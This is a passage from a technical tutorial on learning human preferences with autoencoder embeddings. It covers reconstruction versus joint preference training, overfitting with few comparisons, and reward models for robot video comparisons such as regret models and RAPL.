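| Insert a millimetre-sized connector | 169 | 629 |
| Make a two-legged robot walk | 955 | 469 |
| Make a cheetah-like robot run | 781 | 566 |

The missing decoder doesn't explain the whole difference in the first three rows. Okada and Taniguchi also cropped the images at random and changed how the program predicts the next embedding. Without the cropping, Dreaming's score for reaching the small target fell from 868 to 11.

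The last two rows show the opposite problem. The camera follows the robot, so the program has to judge speed from the floor's movement. In the running task, the embedding trained without reconstruction lost the checkered pattern on the floor. Reconstruction would have kept it, because the floor fills much of the image.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, ran a more controlled test by shrinking the important objects in five standard tasks. In one task, they reduced the target to a third of its size, which cut its area to a ninth and its share of the squared error by roughly as much. Their method has no decoder and trains the embedding to match features of the image without repeating the same information. It did about as well as DreamerV3, a newer version of Dreamer, on 20 standard tasks and substantially better on the five with shrunken objects. DreamerV3 also learns to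 predict the reward, so adding a signal about the task doesn't guarantee that the embedding will keep small objects.

Irrelevant background movement has a similar effect. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) reports that a method without pixel reconstruction matched a reconstruction-based one in plain scenes and clearly beat it in scenes with distracting objects or video backgrounds.

Removing the decoder is not a general solution, however. In Crafter, a survival game, earlier methods without reconstruction did worse than Dreamer, and the new method in *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) only matched it. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), a robot's performance on long tasks improved less without the image decoder. Reconstruction preserves a wide range of information, which is useful when nobody knows in advance what will matter and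 the embedding is long enough to hold that information.

### A case where compression helped

*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) provides evidence for reconstruction-trained embeddings. An autoencoder compressed 12 features of homes in Madrid, such as price, floor area and distance to the metro, into six numbers. A Gaussian process then learned each simulated user's utility from 25 answers and five artificial comparisons based on a rough guess about the user. In the main test, a language model played four kinds of home-seeker, such as a student and a parent.

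The evaluation measured pairwise accuracy on 50 other homes and NDCG@10, a ranking score. NDCG@10 compares the total value of the model's top ten with that of the best possible top ten, giving more weight to higher places. The table compares runs that started from the same guess about the user.

| Homes and simulated users | Accuracy, original features | Accuracy, embedding | NDCG@10, original features | NDCG@10, embedding |
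|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, language model | 0.539 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 0.685 |
| Madrid, statistical model | 0.510 | 0.556 | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Madrid, another language model | 0.504 | 0.565 | 0.610 | 0.575 |
| Munich, language model | 0.544 | 0.492 | 0.697 | 0.592 |
| Munich, statistical model | 0.468 | 0.562 | 0.721 | 0.732 |

The gain from 0.539 to 0.605 is 6.6 percentage points, or a relative gain of 12%. Accuracy improved in four of the five rows, but NDCG@10 improved in only two. The NDCG@10 result matters because a home search depends more on the top of the ranking than on the order of mediocre homes. The accuracy in the fourth row is very uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.22.

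These results are consistent with the variance argument. The compression only halved the number of features, and several, such as floor area and the number of rooms, probably overlap. Eichelbeck and colleagues also rescaled the features first, so no single one could dominate the way brightness does. So the embedding may lose little, while the Gaussian process needs to learn a function of only half as many dimensions from the 30 comparisons.

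The original features may also have done badly because of a problem with the fitting or the choice of questions, since accuracy for the statistical users in Madrid rose at first and then fell as more answers came in. Eichelbeck and colleagues didn't test a linear utility fitted to the 12 original features, which would have been a more demanding comparison because those users had linear utilities.

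They treat the information lost in compression as extra noise in the answers. This is reasonable if the reconstruction errors are small, unbiased and roughly normal. For the cup, each image's error is its entire departure from the average tilt, with variance 1, so comparing two images adds a noise variance of 2. The variance of this person's utility gaps is also 2, so the model would treat all of their preferences as noise.

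The study's answers came from language models, not people. Eichelbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not choose as real home-seekers do, and that the models' answers weren't fully consistent. The study shows that compression can help when answers are scarce, but it is weak evidence that six numbers contain what a real buyer cares about.

### Testing an embedding

We can do a first check without the person by choosing attributes that might matter and measuring them in both the originals and their decoded copies. If the original cups tilt by 0 to 40 degrees and the copies all tilt by about 20, the embedding has lost the tilt. This check can only detect the loss of attributes that somebody thought to measure.

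The next test is to show the person an original beside its decoded copy and ask which is better, with "about the same" as a third option. If the embedding has kept what they care about, they should usually answer "about the same", so the share of those answers is a better measure than how often they choose the original. If the embedding has discarded tilt and the decoder gives every copy an average tilt, someone who likes steep tilts will prefer the original when its tilt is above average and the copy when it is below. They will then choose the original about half the time, even though they have a clear preference in almost every pair.

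Decoded images are often blurry, and a person may prefer the original for its sharpness alone. To avoid this, we can ask them to compare two originals and, later, the two decoded copies. The choice should usually be the same. We also need to repeat some pairs of originals, because people sometimes change their answers anyway. With 50 pairs of each kind, agreement of 82% for the repeated originals and 60% for the copies would be fairly clear evidence of a loss, since the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points.

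If the embedding has no decoder, we can search a large pool of outputs for pairs with almost identical embeddings and ask the person to compare them. If they have strong, repeatable preferences within such pairs, the embedding has discarded something that matters to them.

We can also use the repeated originals to estimate how accurate any model could be. Suppose the person gives the same answer to 82% of repeated pairs, without remembering their earlier answers. If they pick their favourite 90% of the time in every pair, a perfect model would predict 90% of their answers. If they are certain about some pairs and choose at random in the rest, it would predict only 82%. Other patterns of consistency give a figure between these two. A fitted utility that predicts 60% is well short of this range, so the embedding, the form of the utility or the number of answers is inadequate.

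To test whether the embedding is responsible, we can fit one utility on the embedding alone and another on the embedding plus richer features, such as measured attributes, features from an image-text model or more PCA components. If the second has a clearly lower preference loss on held-out answers, the embedding has probably discarded something useful or stored it in a form that the utility can't use.

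*ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2025) gives a medical example of this test. The task was to use recordings of the heart's electrical activity to identify patients whose hearts pump weakly. The score was the probability that a model ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, which is a kind of pairwise accuracy. The best autoencoder embedding scored 0.820 on its own and 0.901 with traditional measurements added, while a neural network using the original signal scored 0.909. The study used more than one test set, so the differences are approximate, but they suggest the embedding had lost information that the traditional measurements supplied.

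That study had thousands of patients, but with 100 answers from one person, a utility with many richer features may do worse just because it has too many weights to learn. An improvement is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one. It helps to start with a few plausible attributes, chosen by looking at the pairs the model got wrong with the most confidence.

The last test is to lengthen the embedding and refit the utility to the same answers. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) finds that the best length for PCA followed by a linear predictor depends on the numbers of unlabelled and labelled examples and on how well the task matches the high-variance directions. The best length therefore changes as the person gives more answers.

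With 100 answers and the linear utility described earlier, a five-number embedding has 20 answers per weight and, by a rough calculation, an accuracy of about 89% if it contains everything that matters. A twenty-number embedding has five answers per weight and an accuracy of about 80%. Missing features add noise, but the five-number embedding still predicts better if it keeps at least about four-fifths of the variance in the utility. If the longer embedding predicts better despite having fewer answers per weight, the shorter one has probably lost something important.

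Even if accuracy stays flat as the embedding grows, the embedding may still be missing something. For the person who judges only by tilt, accuracy stays at 50% until the embedding includes tilt, then rises sharply. In real images, the decisive feature might be the fortieth component, so a few much longer embeddings, such as 50 or 100 numbers with a strong prior on the weights, are worth trying before giving up.

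## Training the embedding and the utility together

If an embedding has lost something the person cares about, we can use their answers to retrain the encoder as well as to fit the utility. Joint training does this by adding the preference loss to the reconstruction loss and minimising the sum.

### The joint objective and one training round

Suppose we have N outputs, and the person has compared n pairs of them. E is the encoder, D is the decoder and û is the utility model. The joint objective is

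average over the N outputs of ‖y − D(E(y))‖² + λ × average over the n pairs of −log P(winner over loser),

where the response model calculates P from the gap û(E(winner)) − û(E(loser)). The weight λ sets how much the answers count. With λ = 0 we have an ordinary autoencoder, and as λ grows the training depends more and more on the answers alone.

With 5,000 images of cups and 100 answers, one training round has four steps.

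1. Encode all 5,000 images, including those the person has compared.
2. Decode every embedding and average the squared errors.
3. For each of the 100 pairs, calculate the two utilities, turn the gap into a probability, and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the person's actual answers.
4. Multiply the preference loss by λ, add the reconstruction loss, and adjust the encoder, decoder and utility slightly in the direction that reduces the total.

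With large datasets, each round uses a random batch of outputs and pairs instead of all of them. Training continues until the preference loss on held-out answers stops falling.

Only the reconstruction loss affects the decoder, and only the preference loss affects the utility, but both affect the encoder. Suppose the person picks the more tilted of two equally bright cups. If the embedding contains only brightness, the predicted utility gap is zero, the predicted probability of this choice is 50%, and the preference loss for the pair is 0.69. Adding some information about tilt to the embedding would let the utility distinguish the cups and reduce this loss. But if the embedding then records brightness less precisely, the reconstructions of all 5,000 images get worse.

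Each image gives the autoencoder 4,096 numbers to match, so 5,000 images are enough to learn the main patterns of variation in the outputs. The 100 answers contain at most 100 bits, which are far too few to learn those patterns from scratch but may be enough to determine which of a few known patterns the person cares about.

### When the embedding switches from brightness to tilt

The cup example shows what the weight does. As before, brightness and tilt are independent, with variances of 9 and 1, and the utility equals the tilt. To keep the algebra simple, we replace the preference loss with the squared error in predicting the utility, as if the person could state the utility exactly.

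Let the embedding be a single number with variance 1, and let s be the share of that variance that comes from tilt. The rest comes from brightness. The best linear decoder can then recover a share 1 − s of the variance in brightness and a share s of the variance in tilt. The remaining reconstruction error is

9s + (1 − s) = 1 + 8s.

The best linear utility leaves an error of 1 − s, so the total loss is

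1 + 8s + λ(1 − s) = 1 + λ + (8 − λ)s.

The loss rises with s when λ is below 8, so the best embedding is pure brightness until λ reaches 8 and pure tilt above it. A mixture of the two features is never better than both extremes, and at exactly 8 every mixture is as good as either one. As λ passes 8, pairwise accuracy measured against the true utility jumps from 50% to 100%, and the reconstruction error jumps from 1 to 9.

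The preference term in effect adds λ to the variance of tilt. PCA would keep brightness because its variance is 9 and tilt's is only 1, but the joint objective keeps tilt once 1 + λ is larger than 9.

An embedding with two numbers can hold both brightness and tilt, so both errors are zero. When images have more patterns, a longer embedding reduces the weight needed to keep tilt. Suppose three irrelevant patterns have variances of 9, 4 and 2, and tilt has a variance of 1. The weight needed is 8 with a one-number embedding, 3 with two numbers and 1 with three. With four numbers, the embedding keeps tilt at any weight.

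The switch is also less abrupt when the features are correlated. If brighter images tend to show more tilted cups, a single number can carry information about both brightness and tilt. The table gives the best one-number embedding for several weights.

| Weight | Accuracy, independent features | Accuracy, correlation of 0.5 | Reconstruction error, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 68% | 0.7 |
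| 4 | 50% | 76% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 50% to 100% (tie) | 83% | 2.5 |
| 16 | 100% | 91% | 4.4 |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 5.7 |

Many features of real outputs are correlated, so accuracy will often improve gradually as the weight rises. But testing only a few small weights isn't enough. In the column for independent features, weights of 1, 2 and 4 give no improvement, so someone who tried only those might wrongly conclude that joint training doesn't help.

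### Choosing the weight

The threshold of 8 depends on using squared error. With the real preference loss, a brightness-only embedding has an average loss of 0.69 per answer. For the person in the earlier example who picks the better output about 73% of the time, even a perfect model has an average loss of about 0.54. Switching to tilt therefore lowers the preference loss by only 0.15 per answer but still adds 8 to the reconstruction error, so the weight has to exceed about 52. For a person who never makes errors, the reduction approaches 0.69 and the threshold is about 12.

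The way the software scales the reconstruction loss matters even more. These calculations sum the squared errors over all the pixels, but many programs average them, which divides the reconstruction loss by 4,096 and reduces the threshold from 52 to about 0.013. A weight from another project is therefore of little use unless the losses have the same scale. It's better to try several weights, each about ten times the last, and compare the preference loss on held-out answers.

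Even a weight above the threshold doesn't guarantee that the embedding will learn tilt. Suppose the autoencoder has already learned brightness and the utility correctly gives it no weight. Because the utility is flat, adding a little tilt to the embedding changes none of the predicted answers, so the preference loss gives the encoder no gradient. Making the utility steeper doesn't help either, because the embedding contains no tilt. This is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Small random differences usually move training away from it, but this can take a long time. We can reduce the problem by starting the utility with random, nonzero weights and comparing several runs.

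### Weights and sparse comparisons in traffic prediction

Cao, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Generative Trajectory Prediction via Weak Preference Alignment*, measured the effect of the weight in a related problem. Their program predicts the paths of road users, and they wanted one number in its embedding to control the predicted speed. During training, the program decodes a pair of paths, each from a different value of this number, and a formula determines which path is faster. The preference loss penalises the program if the higher value gives the slower path.

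They varied both the weight and the share of pairs that the formula compared. After training, they set the number to nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and counted the road users for whom a higher value ever gave a slower path. Without the preference loss, this happened for 82% of road users. The table gives the best of three runs for each setting.

| Weight | Share of pairs compared | Weight × share | Road users with a violation |
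|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 57% |
| 32 | 2.5% | 0.8 | 39% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.0 | 2.2% |
| 32 | 5% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 2.0 | 0.1% |

The change is about as abrupt as in the cup example with independent features. It depends on the product of the weight and the share, partly because Cao and colleagues averaged their loss over all the pairs, including those without a comparison. When comparisons are rare, this averaging dilutes the preference term, and a larger weight makes up for it. The joint objective above avoids the dilution by averaging only over the pairs that the person compared.

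Adding control over speed reduced accuracy very little. With an embedding of 32 numbers, the average position error of the best of five predictions was 2.63 metres with the preference loss and 2.62 without it. This fits the calculation that longer embeddings can meet both aims at once.

The average over the three runs was much worse than the best run. Violation rates were high at every share of compared pairs, because some runs never learned to order the speeds. Cao and colleagues suspect that the two losses sometimes require conflicting changes to the decoder, since in their method the preference loss doesn't reach the encoder. They could identify the failed runs by checking speeds on validation data, but with 100 human answers it would be much harder to tell a failed run from an unlucky set of test pairs.

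Their comparisons also came from an exact formula for an attribute chosen in advance. A person's answers are noisier and don't show how to change an output to improve it, so we can't use the 5% in the table to work out how many questions a person would have to answer. To use human answers, Cao and colleagues suggest first fitting a Bradley-Terry model to them, then using that model in place of the formula.

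### An embedding for both reconstruction and judgements

Feng and colleagues apply the idea to the full search problem. They designed their embedding both to minimise reconstruction error and to help predict human judgements accurately. They argue that earlier methods either can't handle such large outputs or ignore the information in them, which wastes data.

Modeling the utility directly as a function of the input x is an example of that waste. Two very different prompts can produce almost the same picture, and a person who likes one picture will almost certainly like the other. A model that uses only the prompts needs further answers from the person to learn this, which it could have inferred immediately from the pictures.

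Feng and colleagues report that their approach improves significantly over baseline methods. This is encouraging, but the result is for the whole approach, which combines the embedding with Bayesian optimisation. We can't tell from it how much using the answers to help train the embedding improved the search, compared with using a frozen autoencoder.

### JoCo: joint training without reconstruction

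Maus, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Composite Latent Space Bayesian Optimization*, drop the reconstruction loss. They argue that reconstructing the output is "not actually a goal but merely a means to an end". Their method, JoCo, learns from scores instead of comparisons and has four parts:

- an encoder for the input x
- an encoder for the output y
- a Gaussian process that predicts the output's embedding from the input's embedding
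- a Gaussian process that predicts the score from the output's embedding.

The loss is the negative log-probability of the output embeddings given the inputs, plus the negative log-probability of the scores given the output embeddings. The program can predict a constant embedding perfectly from any input, so the score term is needed to make the embedding informative. The first term is useful because the search controls only x, and this term favours output features that the program can predict from x and therefore change by choosing x. Training the embedding to reconstruct the outputs would instead use part of it to encode large random variation in a simulator's results.

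After each trial, JoCo encodes the 20 latest inputs and outputs, calculates both terms, and updates all four parts in one pass. It then uses the updated model to choose the next input.

One of the test problems is to plan a path for a rover. The input is 20 points that define a smooth curve, the output is the resulting trajectory, and the score depends on how well the rover gets from start to goal without hitting obstacles. Maus and colleagues tested how well three models predicted the scores of trials left out of training. The root mean square error was 27.9 for an ordinary Gaussian process on the inputs, 20.8 for one with a trained encoder for the inputs, and 20.1 for JoCo.

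Most of the improvement on this task therefore came from training an encoder for the inputs. Also using the trajectories reduced the error by only another 3%, which could be chance because the data came from a single search. The benefit was much clearer in a pollutant-spread task, where the errors were 14.4, 6.4 and 4.2. In the searches, JoCo did better than every baseline on all nine test problems, averaged over 40 runs.

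Maus and colleagues also tried two variants, one that fitted the four parts once and then left them fixed, and one that updated the two encoders separately, each with its own Gaussian process. Both made the searches substantially worse overall, although separate updates did less harm on some of the artificial problems.

To use JoCo with comparisons, we could replace the score term with the preference loss. But every trial in these experiments came with a score, so the experiments don't show how many comparisons are needed to train the output encoder. When there are few comparisons, adding a reconstruction term seems sensible, because it makes the embedding keep information from outputs that nobody has judged.

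### Overfitting with few answers

With a frozen five-number embedding and a linear utility, the answers have to determine five weights. If the answers also train the encoder, they can have to determine thousands. Even the small encoder in *ConjointNet* (2025), which compresses 276 numbers into two through a layer of 128, has about 35,600 weights.

Suppose a person has compared 100 pairs of outputs, and each output appeared in only one pair. A flexible encoder can use accidental details of each output to put all 100 winners at one end of the embedding space and all 100 losers at the other. The preference loss on those comparisons then falls almost to zero, but the model has learned nothing that helps it predict the person's choices on new pairs.

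The reconstruction loss only prevents the encoder from memorising answers if doing so makes the decoded images worse. In the cup example with a two-number embedding, replacing tilt with accidental details would add 1 to the reconstruction error. With a third number, the encoder would have little left to record except random pixel noise, perhaps a pattern with a variance of 0.01. It could use that number to memorise answers instead, adding only 0.01 to the error. So extra dimensions make it easier to keep the features that matter, but also easier to overfit.

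Siivola, González and colleagues (2021), in *Good practices for Bayesian Optimization of high dimensional structured spaces*, found that joint training often overfit. They used variational autoencoders, which give each object a distribution of possible embeddings instead of a single point. In one version, they trained the autoencoder without scores and then froze it. In the other, they trained it jointly with a Gaussian process that predicted the scores. Each search started with ten scored objects, and they compared embedding sizes of three to six numbers.

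There were three tasks. One was to find a good forecasting model for airline passenger numbers, another was to find the largest rectangle in a 10-by-10 image, and the third was to find a molecule with drug-like properties. Joint training did better only on the rectangles. On the other two tasks, Siivola and colleagues blame overfitting for its worse results, even though they updated the autoencoder only once every ten trials to limit the problem. (The paper's conclusion lists the rectangles among the failures instead of the molecules, which appears to be a slip.)

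They attribute the exception to the best rectangle being outside the autoencoder's training data, so a good search required large changes to the embedding. On the other tasks, the frozen embedding was apparently good enough, and joint training mostly added ways to overfit. This suggests using joint training only after a test shows that the frozen embedding is inadequate.

Siivola and colleagues tried only three tasks. They also added the two losses without an adjustable weight, and a smaller weight on the scores might have prevented some of the overfitting. But a score usually contains more information than a comparison, so ten comparisons would probably lead to more overfitting than ten scores.

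A penalty on large weights is another defence. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) adds the sum of the squared weights to its preference loss. Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of penalty and adjusted its strength so that the loss on validation data stayed 10% to 50% above the loss on training data. A much larger gap means the model is memorising answers, and a gap close to zero suggests the penalty may be too strong. We can check the same gap in joint training and, if it is large, reduce λ, shorten the embedding or stop earlier.

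Wrong answers can also do more damage than usual, because they distort the embedding as well as the utility. *Robust Ordinal VAE* (2019) trains a variational autoencoder with noisy comparisons and estimates whether each one is trustworthy, so that those that aren't can be ignored. It was more robust than the alternatives when the researchers flipped some of the labels at random.

This approach could backfire when answers are scarce and the embedding is missing a feature. If the model includes only brightness, a person's consistent choices about tilt look like random errors, and discarding them removes the evidence that tilt is missing. It would be safer to repeat the questions with the most surprising answers before treating those answers as mistakes.

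### Keeping the utility in step with a changing embedding

Every update to the encoder changes what the numbers in the embedding mean. Suppose larger values of z stand for more tilt, and a Gaussian process has learned that the person likes larger values. Retraining could reverse the scale, so that larger values stand for less tilt. The decoder can reverse its scale too, so the reconstructions are just as good as before. But if we keep the old Gaussian process, it will rank the cups backwards.

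The remedy is to store the full outputs that the person compared, encode them again after each update, and refit the utility to the same answers. This is quick for a few hundred outputs. Eichelbeck and colleagues outline a version for their housing recommender that stores only the embeddings. When new listings justify retraining the autoencoder, the program decodes the stored embeddings with the old decoder, encodes the results with the new encoder, and refits the utility. This works because their program shows people decoded homes, so the old decoder can reproduce exactly what each person saw.

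Even without retraining, an output's embedding may differ from the one used to create it. Siivola and colleagues decoded embeddings from outside the range of the training data, then encoded the results. The new embeddings were closer to the training data. If a person judges an output made this way, we should pair their answer with the embedding we get by encoding that output.

We also have to set the length-scale again. If retraining doubles the width of the embedding, a length-scale of 1 covers half as much of the variation in the outputs, and the model will treat similar outputs as less related than before. Rescaling each dimension of the embedding to a variance of 1 reduces this problem, but it is still best to choose a new length-scale.

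The model's uncertainty is harder to correct. A standard Gaussian process treats the embedding as exact, so its uncertainty doesn't account for the chance that the encoder has overfitted or dropped a feature. As with neural-network utilities, training several encoders gives a rough estimate of this extra uncertainty but takes several times as much computation.

A reasonable schedule is to update only the utility while the person is answering, which takes little time, and to retrain the encoder after every 10 or 20 answers. After each retraining, the program needs to refit the utility before choosing the next pair. JoCo's more frequent updates worked well in its experiments, but each of its trials supplied a score rather than a comparison.

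### Freeze, fine-tune or train everything

Joint training is one of four ways to use the answers.

The simplest approach is to freeze the embedding and fit only the utility. *ConjointNet* trains its autoencoder without using people's choices, then trains a separate network on those choices. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* fits a small network to ready-made embeddings of prompts and refits it after each new answer. Freezing can also be used with larger datasets. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) trains a small network on features from fixed SigLIP encoders, using about 36,000 pairs of images. It also trains the network on the images' visual attributes, with targets from an autoencoder that is also fixed. Extra supervision like this can serve some of the same purpose as a reconstruction loss.

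*ConjointNet* reports successful reconstruction from its two-number embedding, but that alone doesn't show that the embedding contains what people choose by.

Fine-tuning only the last layer changes less of the encoder than joint training does. If that layer and the utility are both linear, training them on the preference loss is equivalent to fitting a linear utility to the previous layer's output. With *ConjointNet*'s encoder, the utility would then have 128 weights instead of two. By the earlier rule of ten answers per weight, fitting it would take about 1,300 answers, though a strong prior can reduce that. Fine-tuning can recover tilt if only the last layer discarded it, but not if an earlier layer did. The decoder will no longer match the new embedding, but we can retrain it on unlabelled outputs without asking the person more questions.

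Training on the preference loss alone corresponds to a very large λ. Bethi and colleagues trained their network for paintings this way, on fixed ResNet-50 features and without a decoder. This is the most direct way to predict one person's choices. But for the person who judges cups by tilt, the embedding would not encode brightness. If that person later cared about brightness, or someone else used the same system, we would need to retrain the encoder.

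| Option | What the answers train | Rough number of answers | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the embedding | Utility only | 20 or more for a short embedding | Existing decoder still works |
| Fine-tune the last layer | Utility and last layer of the encoder | A few hundred | Needs retraining |
| Joint training | Utility and encoder | A few hundred, plus thousands of unlabelled outputs | Trained at the same time |
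| Preference loss only | Utility and encoder | Several hundred for simple outputs, thousands for images | None |

These numbers are rough judgements, because none of the studies compares all four options on the same human answers. The right number also depends on how consistent the person is and how large the network is. Christiano and colleagues found 700 comparisons enough for simulated robots. Bethi and colleagues used 140 pairs for each person and predicted tastes in paintings only slightly better than chance.

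The search needs a decoder only if it creates candidates by choosing an embedding and decoding it into a new output. The decoder must then be good, which favours freezing or joint training. If the search instead chooses an input x and runs a simulator or generator, it only has to encode the result. Reconstruction is then useful only for training, and JoCo's approach of predicting the embedding from x may be a better use of the unlabelled runs.

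For most projects with one person and fewer than about 200 answers, freezing the embedding is the best place to start. If the embedding fails the tests in the previous section, adding a measured attribute or a few more dimensions usually takes less work than retraining the encoder. Joint training is worth considering when these changes don't help, many unlabelled outputs are available, and nobody can say which feature is missing.

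We can compare the options on the same answers only if we train the encoder without the held-out ones. A common mistake is to train the embedding on all the answers and hold some out only when fitting the utility. The encoder has already been trained on the test pairs, so joint training will look better than freezing even if the encoder has only memorised them. For each held-out group, we have to retrain the encoder, starting from the version we had before collecting any answers.

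## Learning from comparisons of trajectories and videos

A person who compares two videos of a robot gives one answer about dozens or hundreds of moments. If they prefer the video without a spill, their answer doesn't show when the spill happened in the other video. To improve the robot's controller, we usually need a value for each moment, so the model has to divide the credit for each answer among the moments.

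### Adding up the moments

The standard model gives each moment t of a clip a reward r(y_t), where y_t is what the camera or sensors record at that moment. It assumes that the clip's utility is the sum of these rewards:

u(clip) = r(y₁) + r(y₂) + … + r(y_T).

As with other outputs, Bradley-Terry then turns the difference between two clips' utilities into a probability. Christiano and colleagues made this form standard in 2017. They trained a neural network to learn r from people's answers while using reinforcement learning to train the robot to maximize the predicted reward. The robot's latest attempts supplied new clips to compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so that a mistake on an easy pair wouldn't distort the fit too much.

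Because this model sums the reward r over all moments, the timing of a good event doesn't matter, and two spills are exactly twice as bad as one. The sum also can't represent a preference about order, such as wanting the plate on the table before the cup, unless r depends on what happened earlier. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) therefore calculates each moment's reward from the whole video up to that point.

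A single answer gives every moment in a clip equal credit or blame. If the model gave the person's choice a probability of p, the preference loss pushes up the reward of every moment in the chosen clip with strength 1 − p, and pushes down the reward of every moment in the rejected clip with the same strength. A moment's reward stands out only after many answers, when similar moments have appeared more often in chosen clips than in rejected ones.

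This doesn't always mean that we need more answers. If the reward is a weighted sum of the d numbers in an embedding, the clip's utility is the same weighted sum of their totals over the clip, so there are still only d weights to fit. But errors that add up over a clip can hide a brief event. Suppose the fitted reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every frame, and each clip has 50 frames. The error in the utility gap between two clips then has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √100 = 2, which is twice the effect of a one-frame spill that lowers utility by 1.

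Events that always occur together cause a worse problem, as with the tilted cups that also had larger handles. If the robot retracts its arm every time it puts down a cup, we can't tell from the answers which of the two actions earns the reward.

Shorter clips narrow down which part of the behavior accounts for a person's preference, but people need some time to understand what they are seeing. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. They chose the shortest length beyond which the time people took to judge clips grew in proportion to clip length.

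Comparisons never determine the zero point of a utility. If the clips are equally long, they don't determine the zero point of r either, so we can add the same constant to the reward at every moment without changing the predicted answers. This is harmless if the task always takes the same time. But if the robot can finish early, a large positive constant rewards it for stalling, and a large negative one rewards it for ending the task as soon as possible, even by failing. Comparing clips of different lengths can determine the constant, but only if people judge clips by their total reward.

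### Asking for several verdicts on one pair

Asking more specific questions can also help with credit assignment. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, a robot moves toast from a tray to a plate. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Because it is hard to say which is better overall, Torne and colleagues let people name the qualities that matter and pick a winner on each one. For the toast task, they collected 295 pairwise comparisons and more than 1,477 judgements on single qualities, about five per pair. Each judgement took less time than an overall preference because the person watched the two videos only once for all five.

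They fitted a single reward model that takes the name of the quality as an input. In an example where the robot set a table, the rewards for separate qualities rose when the robot placed the plates, the cup and the cutlery. A model trained on overall preferences produced a large spike in reward near the end, when the robot wasn't completing anything. This is only one example, but we would expect this kind of mistake when one answer has to cover a long video.

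On four real tasks, with 20 attempts per method, the robots did an average of 38 percentage points better than with the next best method. Some of this improvement may come from having five times as many labels. In a simulated task where the overall-preference method received the same number of comparisons, the success rates were 84% and 79%, with standard errors of 9 and 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The gain was much clearer in a second simulated task, but in that task the controller could also combine qualities it had never seen together, such as high speed and the correct target.

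### Judging decisions instead of rewards

The summed-reward model assumes that people judge what happened in the clip. They may instead judge how well the robot acted, given the situation it was in. The regret model formalises this idea. A clip's regret is the reward that the robot lost through poor decisions:

regret = best possible reward from the start − (reward collected + best possible reward from the end).

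The person is more likely to choose the clip with less regret, and the logistic function again gives the probability.

For example, suppose a robot carries a cup to a table at one metre per second. It loses 1 unit of reward each second and gains 10 for delivering the cup, which ends the task. In clip A, the robot starts one metre from the table, moves a metre in the wrong direction, turns round and delivers the cup. In clip B, it starts eight metres away and moves three metres straight towards the table. Both clips last three seconds.

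| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | 7 | −3 |
| Best possible reward from the start | 9 | 2 |
| Best possible reward from the end | 0 | 5 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

The summed-reward model scores A higher than B by 10 and predicts that the person will choose B about once in 22,000 answers. The regret model predicts that they will choose B 88% of the time, because the robot made no mistakes in B.

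Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed this model in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). They taught people the rewards in a simple delivery game and then asked them to compare short clips of it. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. I find this plausible for short clips, because it would be odd to blame a robot for starting far from its goal. But the evidence comes from a game whose rules the participants had just learned.

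The two models agree when both clips start in the same situation and run until the task ends, because the best possible reward from the start is then the same for both and no reward remains after the end. Showing people complete attempts from the same start therefore avoids the problem, but it makes it harder to tell which actions led to their preference.

If people answer by regret but we fit summed reward, the fitted r measures the quality of each decision. In the example, moving towards the table would get 0 and moving away would get −2, wherever the robot was. A controller can still learn from this, since the best move always has the highest value. But r is a badly wrong measure of how much the person values an outcome, because it gives the same score to a robot eight metres from the table and one about to deliver the cup.

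Fitting the regret model properly takes a lot of computation, because we have to work out the best possible behaviour for every reward function we consider. Contrastive preference learning avoids this by training the controller directly on the comparisons. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) combines this method with answers from Gemini, Google's vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text), and outperforms earlier methods that built a reward from such a model's feedback. However, the method produces a controller for one task, and we usually want a utility that can rank new outputs.

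### RAPL: rankings that train the encoder

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses people's answers only to train the embedding, in a method called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL).

The person first ranks three videos, say A, B and C, from best to worst. RAPL then adjusts the encoder so that A is closer to B than to C. It uses Bradley-Terry with distances in place of utilities, so the probability of the observed ranking is

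1 / (1 + e^(−(d(A, C) − d(A, B)))),

where d is the distance between two embedded videos.

RAPL calculates d using optimal transport. It encodes each frame separately and divides each video's weight equally among its frames. It then moves the weight from the frames of one video to the frames of the other. Each amount moved is multiplied by the dissimilarity between the two frames' embeddings, and d is the smallest possible sum of these products.

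Once the encoder is trained, RAPL matches each new video to the most similar demonstration in a preferred set. The reward for a frame is the negative of the cost of moving that frame's weight onto the demonstration's frames. Because this comparison determines the reward at each moment, the rankings don't have to.

For example, suppose the person wants a robot to push two objects along together, and the embedding contains only the gap between them. In the demonstration, the gap is 10 cm in all three frames. In a new video, the robot pushes one object ahead of the other, and the gap grows from 10 to 30 to 50 cm. Each frame has a third of the weight, so if the cost is the difference between the two videos' gaps in centimetres, the rewards are 0, −6.7 and −13.3, falling as soon as the objects separate.

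RAPL's matching ignores the order of the frames, so a video played backwards is exactly as far from the demonstration as the same video played forwards. RAPL therefore can't learn a preference about order unless single frames reveal that order.

An embedding that contained only the utility would also satisfy every ranking, because the second-best video is always closer in utility to the best one than the worst is. A direct reward model could therefore use all the information in the rankings. RAPL differs in how it turns that information into a reward.

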